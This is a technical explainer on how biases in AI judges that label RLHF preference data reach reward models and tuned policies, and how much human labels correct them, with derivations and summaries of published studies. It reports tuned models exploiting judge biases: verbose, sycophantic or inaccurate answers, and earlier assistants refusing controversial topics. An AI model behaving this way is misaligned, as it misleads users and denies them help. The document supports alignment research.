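# AI feedback in preference data for RLHF: how a judge's biases reach the reward model, and how much human rating corrects them

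## How AI judges came to label preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert gives this as one reason the data works so well. But human judgments are expensive and slow to collect, so since 2022 developers have used other language models to make many of the comparisons. A language model that compares, scores or ranks responses in place of a human rater is called an AI judge, and training on its labels is called AI feedback, or RLAIF. An AI judge may be biased toward certain kinds of text, such as long answers or answers in standard English. It then matters how much of that bias reaches the tuned model and how many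 human ratings it would take to remove it.

### From a prompt to a tuned model

Suppose a user sends the prompt "My landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?" The policy, which is the language model the developer wants to tune, writes two candidate responses. Response A uses three sentences to suggest asking for an itemised list of deductions, sending a dated letter, and going to small claims court if that fails. Response B gives the same advice in six paragraphs, with headings and some sympathy, but adds an incorrect legal deadline. A rater picks the better response. The two responses and the label recording that choice form a preference pair.

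The developer trains a reward model on many thousands of pairs of responses, each labeled with the rater's choice. The reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score, and training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a rater preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores. The data record which response the rater chose but not why, so training raises the score for whatever the chosen responses tend to have in common, such as length, headings or a warm tone.

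In the last stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. A KL penalty with weight β keeps the policy close to its starting point. When β is small, even small differences in reward can change the policy a lot. If the reward model favors length and formatting, the policy can learn to answer a simple question about a parking fine with six paragraphs and headings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so the labels matter just as much.

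Using an AI judge changes only the labelling step. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave an off-the-shelf model a prompt containing instructions, the text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and ending with a cue for the preferred one. They read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2". The landlord pair might get 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, a soft label that shows how uncertain the judgement is as well as which response is preferred. Because the order of the responses affects a judge's choice, they ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They note that training a reward model on these labels amounts to distillation, in which one model is trained to copy another's behaviour.

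### Two kinds of error behind one accuracy figure

A judge can err at random or err in the same direction whenever some feature is present. The second kind of error is systematic bias, and an overall accuracy figure does not distinguish it from random error.

Suppose careful raters compare 1,000 pairs like the landlord pair, each with a short sound response and a long padded one, and choose the short response in 700 of them. A noisy judge flips 28 percent of the labels regardless of which response the raters chose, so the short responses win 588 pairs. A length-biased judge errs only in favor of length. It picks the long response in 280 of the 700 pairs where the raters chose the short one and labels the other 300 pairs correctly, so the short responses win 420 pairs. Both judges agree with the raters on 720 pairs, but their labels lead to different reward models. A reward model trained on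 the noisy labels still ranks the short response higher, though by a smaller margin, and more labels make its estimate more precise. Training on the length-biased labels makes the model rank the long response higher, and more labels from the same judge only reinforce the wrong ranking.

A consistent judge can still be biased. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites work by Norman and colleagues on two judges in commercial use that had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but severe position bias. Asking the same judge again averages out only random error. Developers can cancel a preference for whichever response comes first by swapping the order of the responses, but this doesn't correct a preference for longer responses, because swapping doesn't change their length.

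### Three ways a judge enters the pipeline

The most direct way to use an AI judge is to let it label every pair. All its errors then go into the training data. A developer can at least discover them by asking people to label a sample of the pairs afresh and looking at where their labels differ from the judge's.

Pre-ranking is harder to check. The judge orders or filters the candidates before any human sees them, or before the developer forms training pairs. Suppose the policy writes two short and two long answers to the landlord question, and the judge keeps only the long ones. Human raters then choose the better of those two. Humans supply every label in the resulting dataset, but no pair can teach the reward model that a short answer was best. More ratings of the surviving pairs can't fix this, because the comparisons with short answers are missing. Filtering by the judge's confidence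 has a related effect. It removes close calls but can keep wrong verdicts, because a strong bias can make the judge confident when it is wrong.

The examples a filter drops may also be far from a random sample. Lyu and Rahmani built a labelling system in which a language model fills in a fixed form about each prompt (its topic, whether it asks for actionable steps, and so on) and written rules turn the answers into a preference. The model returned a usable form for 192 of 200 test prompts. All eight failures were on self-harm prompts labelled harmful in the human reference. Eight is a small number, but a pipeline that discards such failures without reporting them loses coverage of the content where a developer would most want it.

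In the third arrangement, a human rater sees the judge's verdict and confirms or changes it. The rater can catch errors of either kind in the pairs they review. But seeing the verdict can also sway the rater toward it, and a hurried rater may confirm nearly everything. The dataset then counts as human-labelled even though it carries the judge's bias, and the high confirmation rate looks like evidence that the judge is accurate. To check whether it is, a developer needs raters to label some pairs without seeing the verdict.

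### From Constitutional AI to HRLAIF

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large experiment with AI feedback, conducted at Anthropic. In the researchers' earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. The researchers therefore replaced the crowdworkers with a language model for judging harmlessness. The model received a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response fitted the principle better. One principle asked which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

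The reward model's training data combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the AI judge with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. People therefore supplied about 43 percent of the whole dataset but none of the harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic also says in its plain-language account that the model received no human data on harmlessness. The overall percentage does not show that split, and it may not reflect the human share for other groups of prompts within a dataset, such as those in a dialect.

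Soft labels, which kept the judge's probabilities, worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and Bai and colleagues had to limit them to between 40 and 60 percent to keep the tuned model from giving more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers rated the final models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models tuned on human harmlessness labels. Part of that gap may come from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers who supplied the labels chose the more harmless response, while those in the final tests were told to favour a response that explained its objection over an evasive one. Bai and colleagues point out that the human-label models were therefore trained to one standard and tested on another. They also found that too much training could lead models to use stock phrases,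 such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", in replies to most hostile prompts. Their experiments do not show how much of this came from the judge and how much from the reward model.

Constitutional AI mixed AI and human labels, so it did not show how AI feedback compares with human feedback on the same task. Lee and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained one policy on each kind of feedback, starting both from a baseline model that had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but no reinforcement learning. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71 percent of the time and the human-feedback policy 73 percent of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators favored neither policy when they compared the two directly. On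 harmless dialogue, they judged 88 percent of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76 percent for the human-feedback policy and 64 percent for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. In the set-up they tried, combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

The judge matched human labels on 78 percent of summarization pairs, while earlier work had put agreement between human raters at 73 to 77 percent. That comparison probably favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues had kept only the summarization pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. On the two dialogue tasks, the best prompts reached 69 and 72 percent. An average over a whole test set is also a poor measure of a bias confined to a small part of it, because a judge could mislabel every prompt in one dialect and barely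 change the average. Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback may transfer the judge's biases to the preferences, and that training may amplify them.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured an AI judge's accuracy separately for each main category of prompt. The team at Tencent used gpt-3.5-turbo to label nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then had people check 500 pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, the judge was right on 78 percent of pairs in open question answering, 56 percent in mathematics and 48 percent in multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would get 50. Some of the errors were systematic, as the judge tended to give higher scores to responses with more detail and a more attractive style, whether or not the answer was correct.

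After training on these labels, the policy beat its starting model in 58 percent of human comparisons, but the share of its responses that evaluators found satisfactory fell from 62.9 to 58.3 percent. In one example from Li and colleagues, the task was to supply the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The starting model gave only the line, while the tuned model gave a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately. The test had only 240 prompts, so the drop in satisfaction amounts to 11 responses, but the average score on standard benchmarks also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

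Their remedy, the "hybrid" in the title, first checked each response to a mathematics or multiple-choice prompt against a known answer. Correct responses automatically ranked above incorrect ones, and the judge ranked only the correct ones. Label accuracy in both categories rose to 80 percent or more, and satisfaction after training reached 65 percent. The judge was an early model, so these percentages are dated. But the remedy still depends on answer keys, which don't exist for tone, tact on a sensitive subject, or whether a reply in dialect is as good as one in standard English.

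### Who labels what in 2025 and 2026

In recent technical reports, AI judges and even simpler rules do work that crowdworkers once did. The most detailed account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its Instruct model was trained with DPO on preference pairs from about 260,000 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter version. For 125,000 pairs, the developers took a response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) as the winner and one from a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B) as the loser, without comparing the two. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs, with responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were synthetic multi-turn conversations.

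When the Olmo team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and refreshed the pool of models, their first attempts brought no gains. They also observed that preference pipelines often promote wordy responses, and took separate steps against length bias. Removing the judge does not by itself make the labels neutral, because the size rule rewards anything the larger model does more often than the smaller one. Training only on pairs labeled by this rule left the 7-billion-parameter model more prone to agree with a user's mistaken or stated views than training only on the GPT-judged pairs did.

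The Chinese company DeepSeek uses its own model as the judge. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model supplies feedback on open-ended questions during its own alignment, with several votes per question. Taking six votes instead of one raised its score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6. For the next model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers averaged the scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by more than 1. The judge therefore both labelled and filtered the data. Random order reduces position bias but doesn't quite remove it, because if the draws are independent, one pair in eight gets the same order all four times. Averaging also doesn't remove biases toward features of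 the text itself, such as a confident tone.

Much less is public about other commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He calls a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of human labels small, and says that many new teams leave out human data altogether. Even an outsider who had the labels could not reconstruct why a judge chose as it did. Lyu and Rahmani observe that a judge returns a verdict and sometimes a rationale, but stores no separate record of intermediate decisions, such as whether it read a request as asking for instructions.

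Where human labels remain, "human preference" means the choices of particular raters working under particular instructions. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. In NVIDIA's human-labelled dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators sometimes disagreed so much that their ratings cancelled out, and they slightly favoured the response shown second. Before Constitutional AI, crowdworkers rewarded evasive responses while following the instructions they were given. Adding human ratings pulls a reward model toward what those raters would choose, so if they mark down the same dialect as the AI judge does, their labels will reinforce its error.

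## Why a consistent preference survives training: the derivation

Two formulas describe how a judge's bias reaches the tuned model. The first gives the scores that a reward model learns from a set of labels, and the second gives the policy that maximizes the expected score minus the KL penalty. Both assume ideal conditions, so they predict the direction of the effect better than its size.

### What the reward model learns

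With r for the score of a response to a prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns the score difference between A and B into the probability that A wins. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 0.85 gives 70 percent and 2.2 gives 90 percent. Conversely, the score difference is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's.

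To fit the scores, a developer minimizes −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over all the labelled pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. Suppose A wins a fraction q of its comparisons with B. If the reward model puts the two responses a distance d apart, the average loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)).

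The slope of this expression is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q. A reward model flexible enough to fit every pair therefore learns the log-odds of the labels it receives, regardless of who supplied them.

Now let r stand for the scores that describe careful human raters, and let φ be 1 for a response in standard English and 0 for a response in dialect. A judge with bias b behaves as though the score were r + b·φ. It prefers A to B with probability

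σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b(φ(A) − φ(B))),

and a reward model trained on its labels learns r + b·φ, give or take a constant that cancels in every comparison. When both responses are in the same variety of English, the b terms cancel too, and the judge's labels are as good as human ones. The bias shows only in mixed pairs, where the standard-English response gets b points for nothing.

The loss can't separate b·φ from r, because a reward model learns whichever features determine the winner in its training pairs, as Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLTHF*. A spurious feature can look just like a relevant one in such data, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this ambiguity doesn't depend on sample size.

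Collecting more AI labels makes the reward model's estimate more precise but leaves the bias in place. If the two responses in each mixed pair are equally good, the correct score gap is 0. But if the judge picks standard English 70 percent of the time, 100 such pairs give an estimated gap of about 0.85, with a 95 percent margin of error of plus or minus 0.43. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate is still about 0.85, and the margin falls to 0.04.

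### How random errors differ

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's bias as any gap between its probability of preferring a response and a human's. Random errors also count as bias under this definition because they move the judge's probability, but they always move it toward 50 percent.

Suppose the true preference is P and each label flips with probability η, whichever response won. The preference in the labels becomes

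P(1 − η) + (1 − P)η = P + (1 − 2P)η.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a policy trained with DPO on such labels ends up with exactly this preference. They cite flip rates of 20 to 40 percent for real preference data. At 40 percent, a true preference of 70 percent becomes 54 percent, and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.16. The better response still has the higher score, as it does at any flip rate below 50 percent.

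The two judges in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs fit these formulas. Careful raters chose the short response 700 times, which gives it a lead of 0.85. The noisy judge chose it 588 times, which reduces the lead to 0.36. The length-biased judge chose it only 420 times, which puts it behind by 0.32, equivalent to a bonus of 1.17 for length.

A developer can overcome random flips with more data. Distinguishing a 70 percent preference from an even split at two standard errors takes about 21 labels, while a 54 percent preference takes about 620. If the flip rate is known, the developer can also invert the formula to recover the original preference. With a flip rate of 40 percent, (0.54 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.7. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes the flip rate is known and suggests choosing it by cross-validation in practice. The same correction increases the error from a systematic bias.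 If a developer assumes a flip rate of 10 percent for the judge who picks standard English 70 percent of the time, the corrected estimate is 75 percent, further from the true 50 percent.

Noise filters have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues drop the pairs with the largest training losses, because a mislabelled pair usually contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. With their full method, the win rate fell by no more than 4 percent even when they flipped 40 percent of labels at random. But a systematic error is part of the pattern. Once a reward model assigns standard English a 70 percent chance of winning, a label favouring dialect has a loss of 1.20, while a label favouring standard English has a loss of only 0.36. The filter would discard the labels favouring dialect first, including any from human raters.

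Random errors still do damage in real training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a policy trained on clean labels with policies trained using DPO after some labels were randomly flipped. A separate reward model judged their responses to 2,000 prompts. DPO's win rate against the clean policy was 45.9 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped and 34.5 percent with 30 percent flipped, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. Liang and colleagues point out that DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly its label contradicts the model's current ranking. This can amplify the influence of wrong labels and may be part of the reason for the loss.

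### From scores to the tuned policy

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability before tuning. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses. Combining the two terms under one average gives

−β × average of log[ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

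The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) turns the expression into −β times the KL divergence between π and a target distribution, plus β log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the target itself:

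π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Tuning reweights the original responses, multiplying a response's weight by exp(1/β) for each additional point of score. Replacing r with r + b·φ multiplies the weight of every standard-English response by a further exp(b/β) and leaves the weights of dialect responses unchanged. So the odds of an answer in standard English are exp(b/β) times what they would have been with unbiased labels, whatever the other scores are.

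Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same algebra to human raters in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that raters who work long hours on distressing material may drift toward warm, validating responses, but they have not measured this drift in real raters. In one of their illustrations, strain affects a fifth of the labels and moves each by 15 percentage points, so the overall preference goes from 50 to 53 percent and the reward gap from 0 to 0.12. At β = 0.1, even that gap would multiply the odds by 3.3. In their model, averaging over more raters doesn't reduce a shift that they all share. Similarly, when one AI judge labels a whole dataset, adding more labels doesn't reduce its bias, because every label shares it.

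DPO produces the same change in log-odds without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the optimal-policy formula to get the reward, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry loss. The Z terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. If the labels favour standard English 70 percent of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the change in log-odds equals 0.85. At β = 0.1, the log-odds have to change by 8.5.

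### Diluting the bias with human labels

Suppose the policy answers the landlord question twice, giving the same advice once in standard English and once in dialect. Two such texts that differ in only one feature form a counterfactual pair. Human raters are indifferent, so they choose the standard-English version 50 percent of the time, while the AI judge chooses it 70 percent of the time. The developer replaces a random share h of the judge's labels on these pairs with human labels and trains on the mixture without recording the source of each label.

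The labels now favour standard English with probability 0.7(1 − h) + 0.5h, which simplifies to 0.7 − 0.2h. The reward gap is the log-odds of this probability.

| Human share h of mixed pairs | Labels favouring standard English | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | about 4,800 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.75 | about 1,900 | 2.1 |
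| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 1.08 |

Human labels reduce the reward gap almost in proportion to their share. But the policy depends on the exponential of the gap divided by β, so when β is small, even a modest remaining gap changes the policy a lot. Suppose the policy starts out using dialect in half its answers, and β = 0.1. After training, it uses dialect in 1.7 percent of its answers if half the labels are human, and in 31 percent if nine-tenths are.

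The share of human labels needed depends heavily on β. To keep the odds factor below 1.1, the developer needs a human share of about 99 percent at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one experiment. Over that range, the required share falls from 99.4 percent at β = 0.05 to 88 percent at β = 1 and 42 percent at β = 5. But the stronger KL penalty at larger β also holds back the improvements the developer wants from tuning.

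The judge's bias does more harm when people actually prefer the dialect, because it can reverse their preference. Suppose the user writes in dialect, and human raters choose the reply in dialect 60 percent of the time, while the judge chooses standard English 70 percent of the time. If half the labels are human, the mixture still favours standard English by 55 to 45. It favours the dialect only when more than two-thirds of the labels are human, and even then less strongly than the raters do.

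In all these figures, h is the human share of the mixed pairs, not of the whole dataset. In Constitutional AI, h was 0 for a bias in judging harmlessness, even though the dataset included many human labels for helpfulness.

Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a few human comparisons into a large set of AI labels doesn't, in general, correct the bias. Replacing AI labels with human ratings is inefficient because each rating corrects only its own pair. Residual correction instead uses the human ratings to estimate the judge's error and subtract it from the training objective.

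### What the idealizations leave out

The factor of 4,800 applies to a policy that has reached the exact optimum. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the model may not be able to represent that optimum, so the change can be far smaller. But the KL penalty only weakly restrains this kind of change. If a policy starts with half its responses in dialect and ends with all of them in standard English, and nothing else changes, its KL divergence from the starting policy is only log 2, or about 0.69. For comparison, Rafailov and colleagues set KL targets of 3 to 12 when they used reinforcement learning to train policies to write positive film reviews.

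The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. If a developer halves every score before tuning, β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.2, and the factor of 4,800 drops to 69. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies.

The derivation also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which analyzes how raters' preference for agreement with the user passes into a tuned model, relaxes the second assumption. It shows that the average reward gap is at least the average bias in log-odds minus a term for the reward model's fitting error. If the reward model misses the true probabilities on mixed pairs by 5 percentage points on average, and all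 the probabilities lie between 20 and 80 percent, a bias of 0.85 still leaves a gap of at least 0.53. A cruder reward model could fail to learn the bias, but it would probably also miss much of the useful signal.

The starting policy limits how much training can change a feature's frequency. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that have the feature. A policy that already answers in standard English 99 percent of the time can lose at most one percentage point of dialect, however large the odds factor.

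The example also assumes that people and the AI judge label random samples of the same kinds of pairs. If people label only the questions about housing, a flexible reward model can learn not to penalize dialect in answers about housing but still penalize it everywhere else. The judge's bias may also vary by topic, in which case no single value of b describes it.

The common practice of recording only the likelier winner makes the effect stronger than the table suggests. If a judge gives standard English a probability of 0.7 in every mixed pair, training on those probabilities produces a reward gap of 0.85. Recording only the likelier winner instead produces labels that favour standard English 100 percent of the time, so the log-odds have no finite value. Xia and colleagues note that DPO can overfit such near-certain preferences and ignore the KL penalty. Constitutional AI prevents this by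 limiting probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which caps the gap for any one pair at 0.41. The limit also caps the gaps between good and bad answers.

Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses, can also undo the benefit of dilution, because only the order of the scores matters. If eight responses are equally good and each has an even chance of being in standard English, any positive bonus for standard English, whether 0.85 or 0.08, means the winner is in standard English 99.6 percent of the time. Real responses differ in quality, so a small bonus decides only near-ties.

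Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with public reward models. They used prompts in which the user states a wrong belief, and for each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment concerns sycophancy rather than dialect, and it doesn't test the size of the exponential factor.

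The remedy the formulas suggest, subtracting b·φ from the reward, may not be enough even if a developer knows b, because features are correlated and training pressure can shift from one to another. When Lamparth and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with a penalty on length, its responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

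### What pre-ranking hides

Pre-ranking can hide a bias even when people label every remaining pair, as in the earlier example of the short and long landlord answers. How much it hides depends on how many mixed pairs are left.

Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers to the landlord question, four in standard English and four in dialect, and human raters will compare two of them. There are 28 ways to choose two answers from eight, and 16 of them give one of each kind, so a random choice produces a mixed pair 57 percent of the time. Now suppose a judge ranks the answers first and passes the top two to the raters. If it always ranks standard English above dialect, both will be in standard English, and the raters will never see a mixed pair.

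Shapira and colleagues point out that only mixed pairs can create a reward gap between two groups of responses, and by the same reasoning, only mixed pairs can remove one. When both responses in every pair are in standard English (φ = 1), adding b·φ to the scores leaves the loss unchanged for any b, so a reward model with a large penalty for dialect and one with no penalty fit the human labels equally well. Whether the trained reward model has the penalty depends on the model that training started from and on how it generalizes from other features. Pre-ranking therefore leaves an existing bias uncorrected, rather than teaching the reward model a bias as biased labels do. If the developer also fine-tunes the policy on the winning responses, every example will be in standard English.

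A less extreme judge does less harm. Suppose it fills the two places one at a time, favoring each standard-English answer over each dialect answer by 7 to 3. Mixed pairs then make up 48 percent of the total, not far below the 57 percent from random choice. The raters' choices can still reveal the bias, although pairs entirely in standard English (45 percent) far outnumber pairs entirely in dialect (7 percent).

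The rule for forming pairs matters as much as the ranking. Lambert describes a method, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, that pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Even with the extreme judge, four of the seven lower-rated answers are in dialect, so 57 percent of pairs are mixed. If the judge's ratings also serve as labels, the standard English answer wins every mixed pair and the reward model learns the bias at full strength. If people label the pairs without seeing the ratings, their labels on the mixed pairs expose the bias. A developer who keeps the top-two rule can leave some prompts out of the ranking and pair their responses at random. Doing this for 1,000 of 10,000 prompts like this one would yield about 570 mixed pairs.

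### Why scores under different prompts don't compare

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward r(x, y) therefore changes no comparison, because f(x) cancels. It also leaves the ideal policy unchanged, because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies every response's weight equally and dividing by Z(x) cancels it. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results.

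This limits what a developer can learn about dialect from a raw score. Suppose a reward model gives a reply 2.1 when the user asks the landlord question in standard English and 1.4 when the user asks it in dialect. The difference of 0.7 could be an arbitrary constant, because shifting every score under the dialect prompt by 0.7 would produce the same preferences and the same ideal policy. A developer can safely compare two responses to the same prompt, such as the reply in standard English and its counterpart in dialect. The constant cancels in that gap, so the developer can then compare the gap across prompts. The same limit applies to audits of dialect bias in real reward models.

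The constant does matter if a developer uses raw scores for something else. A rule that discards every training example scoring below 1.5 would remove the reply to the dialect prompt and keep the same reply to the standard-English prompt, only because of a constant that the preference data never determined.

One way to determine the constants is to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, and that comparisons across prompts can improve label quality. A rater would then have to judge whether an answer about a deposit is better than one about a parking fine, which may be harder to do consistently.

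Another option is to put the scores on a common scale within each prompt. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training coding agents, treats fitted Bradley–Terry scores as relative to one task. It subtracts the mean of each group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant, but the division can restore a bias that human labels had diluted. If eight answers are equally good and differ only in dialect, four against four, standardizing makes the gap between the dialects about 1.9, whether it was 0.85 or 0.08 before. Differences in quality among the answers raise the standard deviation and make this effect smaller.

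## Testing the judge: how its biases are measured

The derivation treated the judge's bonus b for standard English as known, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from the judge's verdicts. Most tests change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the two responses, and record how often the verdict changes. Others compare the verdicts with human labels.

### Swapping the order

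The simplest test is to have the judge compare each pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time, as Lee and colleagues did when labelling. This requires no human labels. The usual measure of position bias is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same position both times.

If the judge returns probabilities, the swap also separates its preference between the answers from the effect of their order. Suppose it gives the short landlord answer a 0.8 chance of winning when that answer comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, is the judge's preference for the short answer, and half their difference, 0.90, is the bonus for coming first.

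Some early judges had severe position bias. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2 and found that the largest judge chose the same position after the two responses were swapped in 18 percent of cases, the middle one in 21 percent and the smallest in 56 percent. Random choices would give 50 percent, so the smallest judge's verdicts depended more on the order than on the responses.

Newer models are still affected by the order of the answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 12.6 percent of the pairs, Gemma 4 26B on 16.3 percent and gpt-oss-120b on 20 percent. These rates are lower than those of the PaLM 2 judges, but those judges saw different pairs, so the figures don't measure progress.

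Averaging over both orders usually improves the labels. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks and found that averaging raised their mean agreement with human labels from 57.7 to 62.5 percent. But on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, agreement fell from 48.3 to 45.6 percent. Position bias had partly hidden length bias, because a judge that sometimes picks whichever answer comes first will sometimes pick the short, correct one by chance, and averaging removes those chance successes.

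### Changing one feature

To detect a judge's preference for long answers, the tester has to change the answers themselves. One design uses counterfactual pairs that differ in length but that people like equally, so the log-odds of the judge choosing the longer answer estimate its bias, b. Another design lengthens the worse answer and counts how many of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong.

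Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used the second design to build JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. For each bias, they drew 500 response pairs from a public dataset with human labels. For seven of the biases (length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail), Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the responses to remove the feature from the better one and add it to the worse one. For gender and race, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better response. For the other three, they left the responses unchanged but reversed their order, added a claim that most people preferred the worse one, or inserted a phrase between them that made the second look like a considered revision.

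Rewriting can change which response is better, so the researchers used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to recheck the pairs with rewritten text or identity statements. They dropped any pair where Gemini's choice no longer matched the human label, leaving 4,504 pairs in all.

Their metric, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the feature is added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 3,777 of the original pairs and changed to the wrong answer on 384 of those, a rate of 10.2 percent. Counting only originally correct verdicts excludes mistakes the judge was already making from lack of knowledge, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36.

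The table shows seven of the 18 judges and reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column is the percentage of all pairs whose verdict changed from correct to wrong, minus the percentage whose verdict changed from wrong to correct.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy before (%) | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Position (%) | All biases (%) | Net accuracy lost (points) |
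|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned as a judge) | 66.1 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama (reward model) | 83.0 | 15.5 | 20.4 | n/a | 11.4 | 1.5 |
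| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | n/a | 23.3 | 14.2 |

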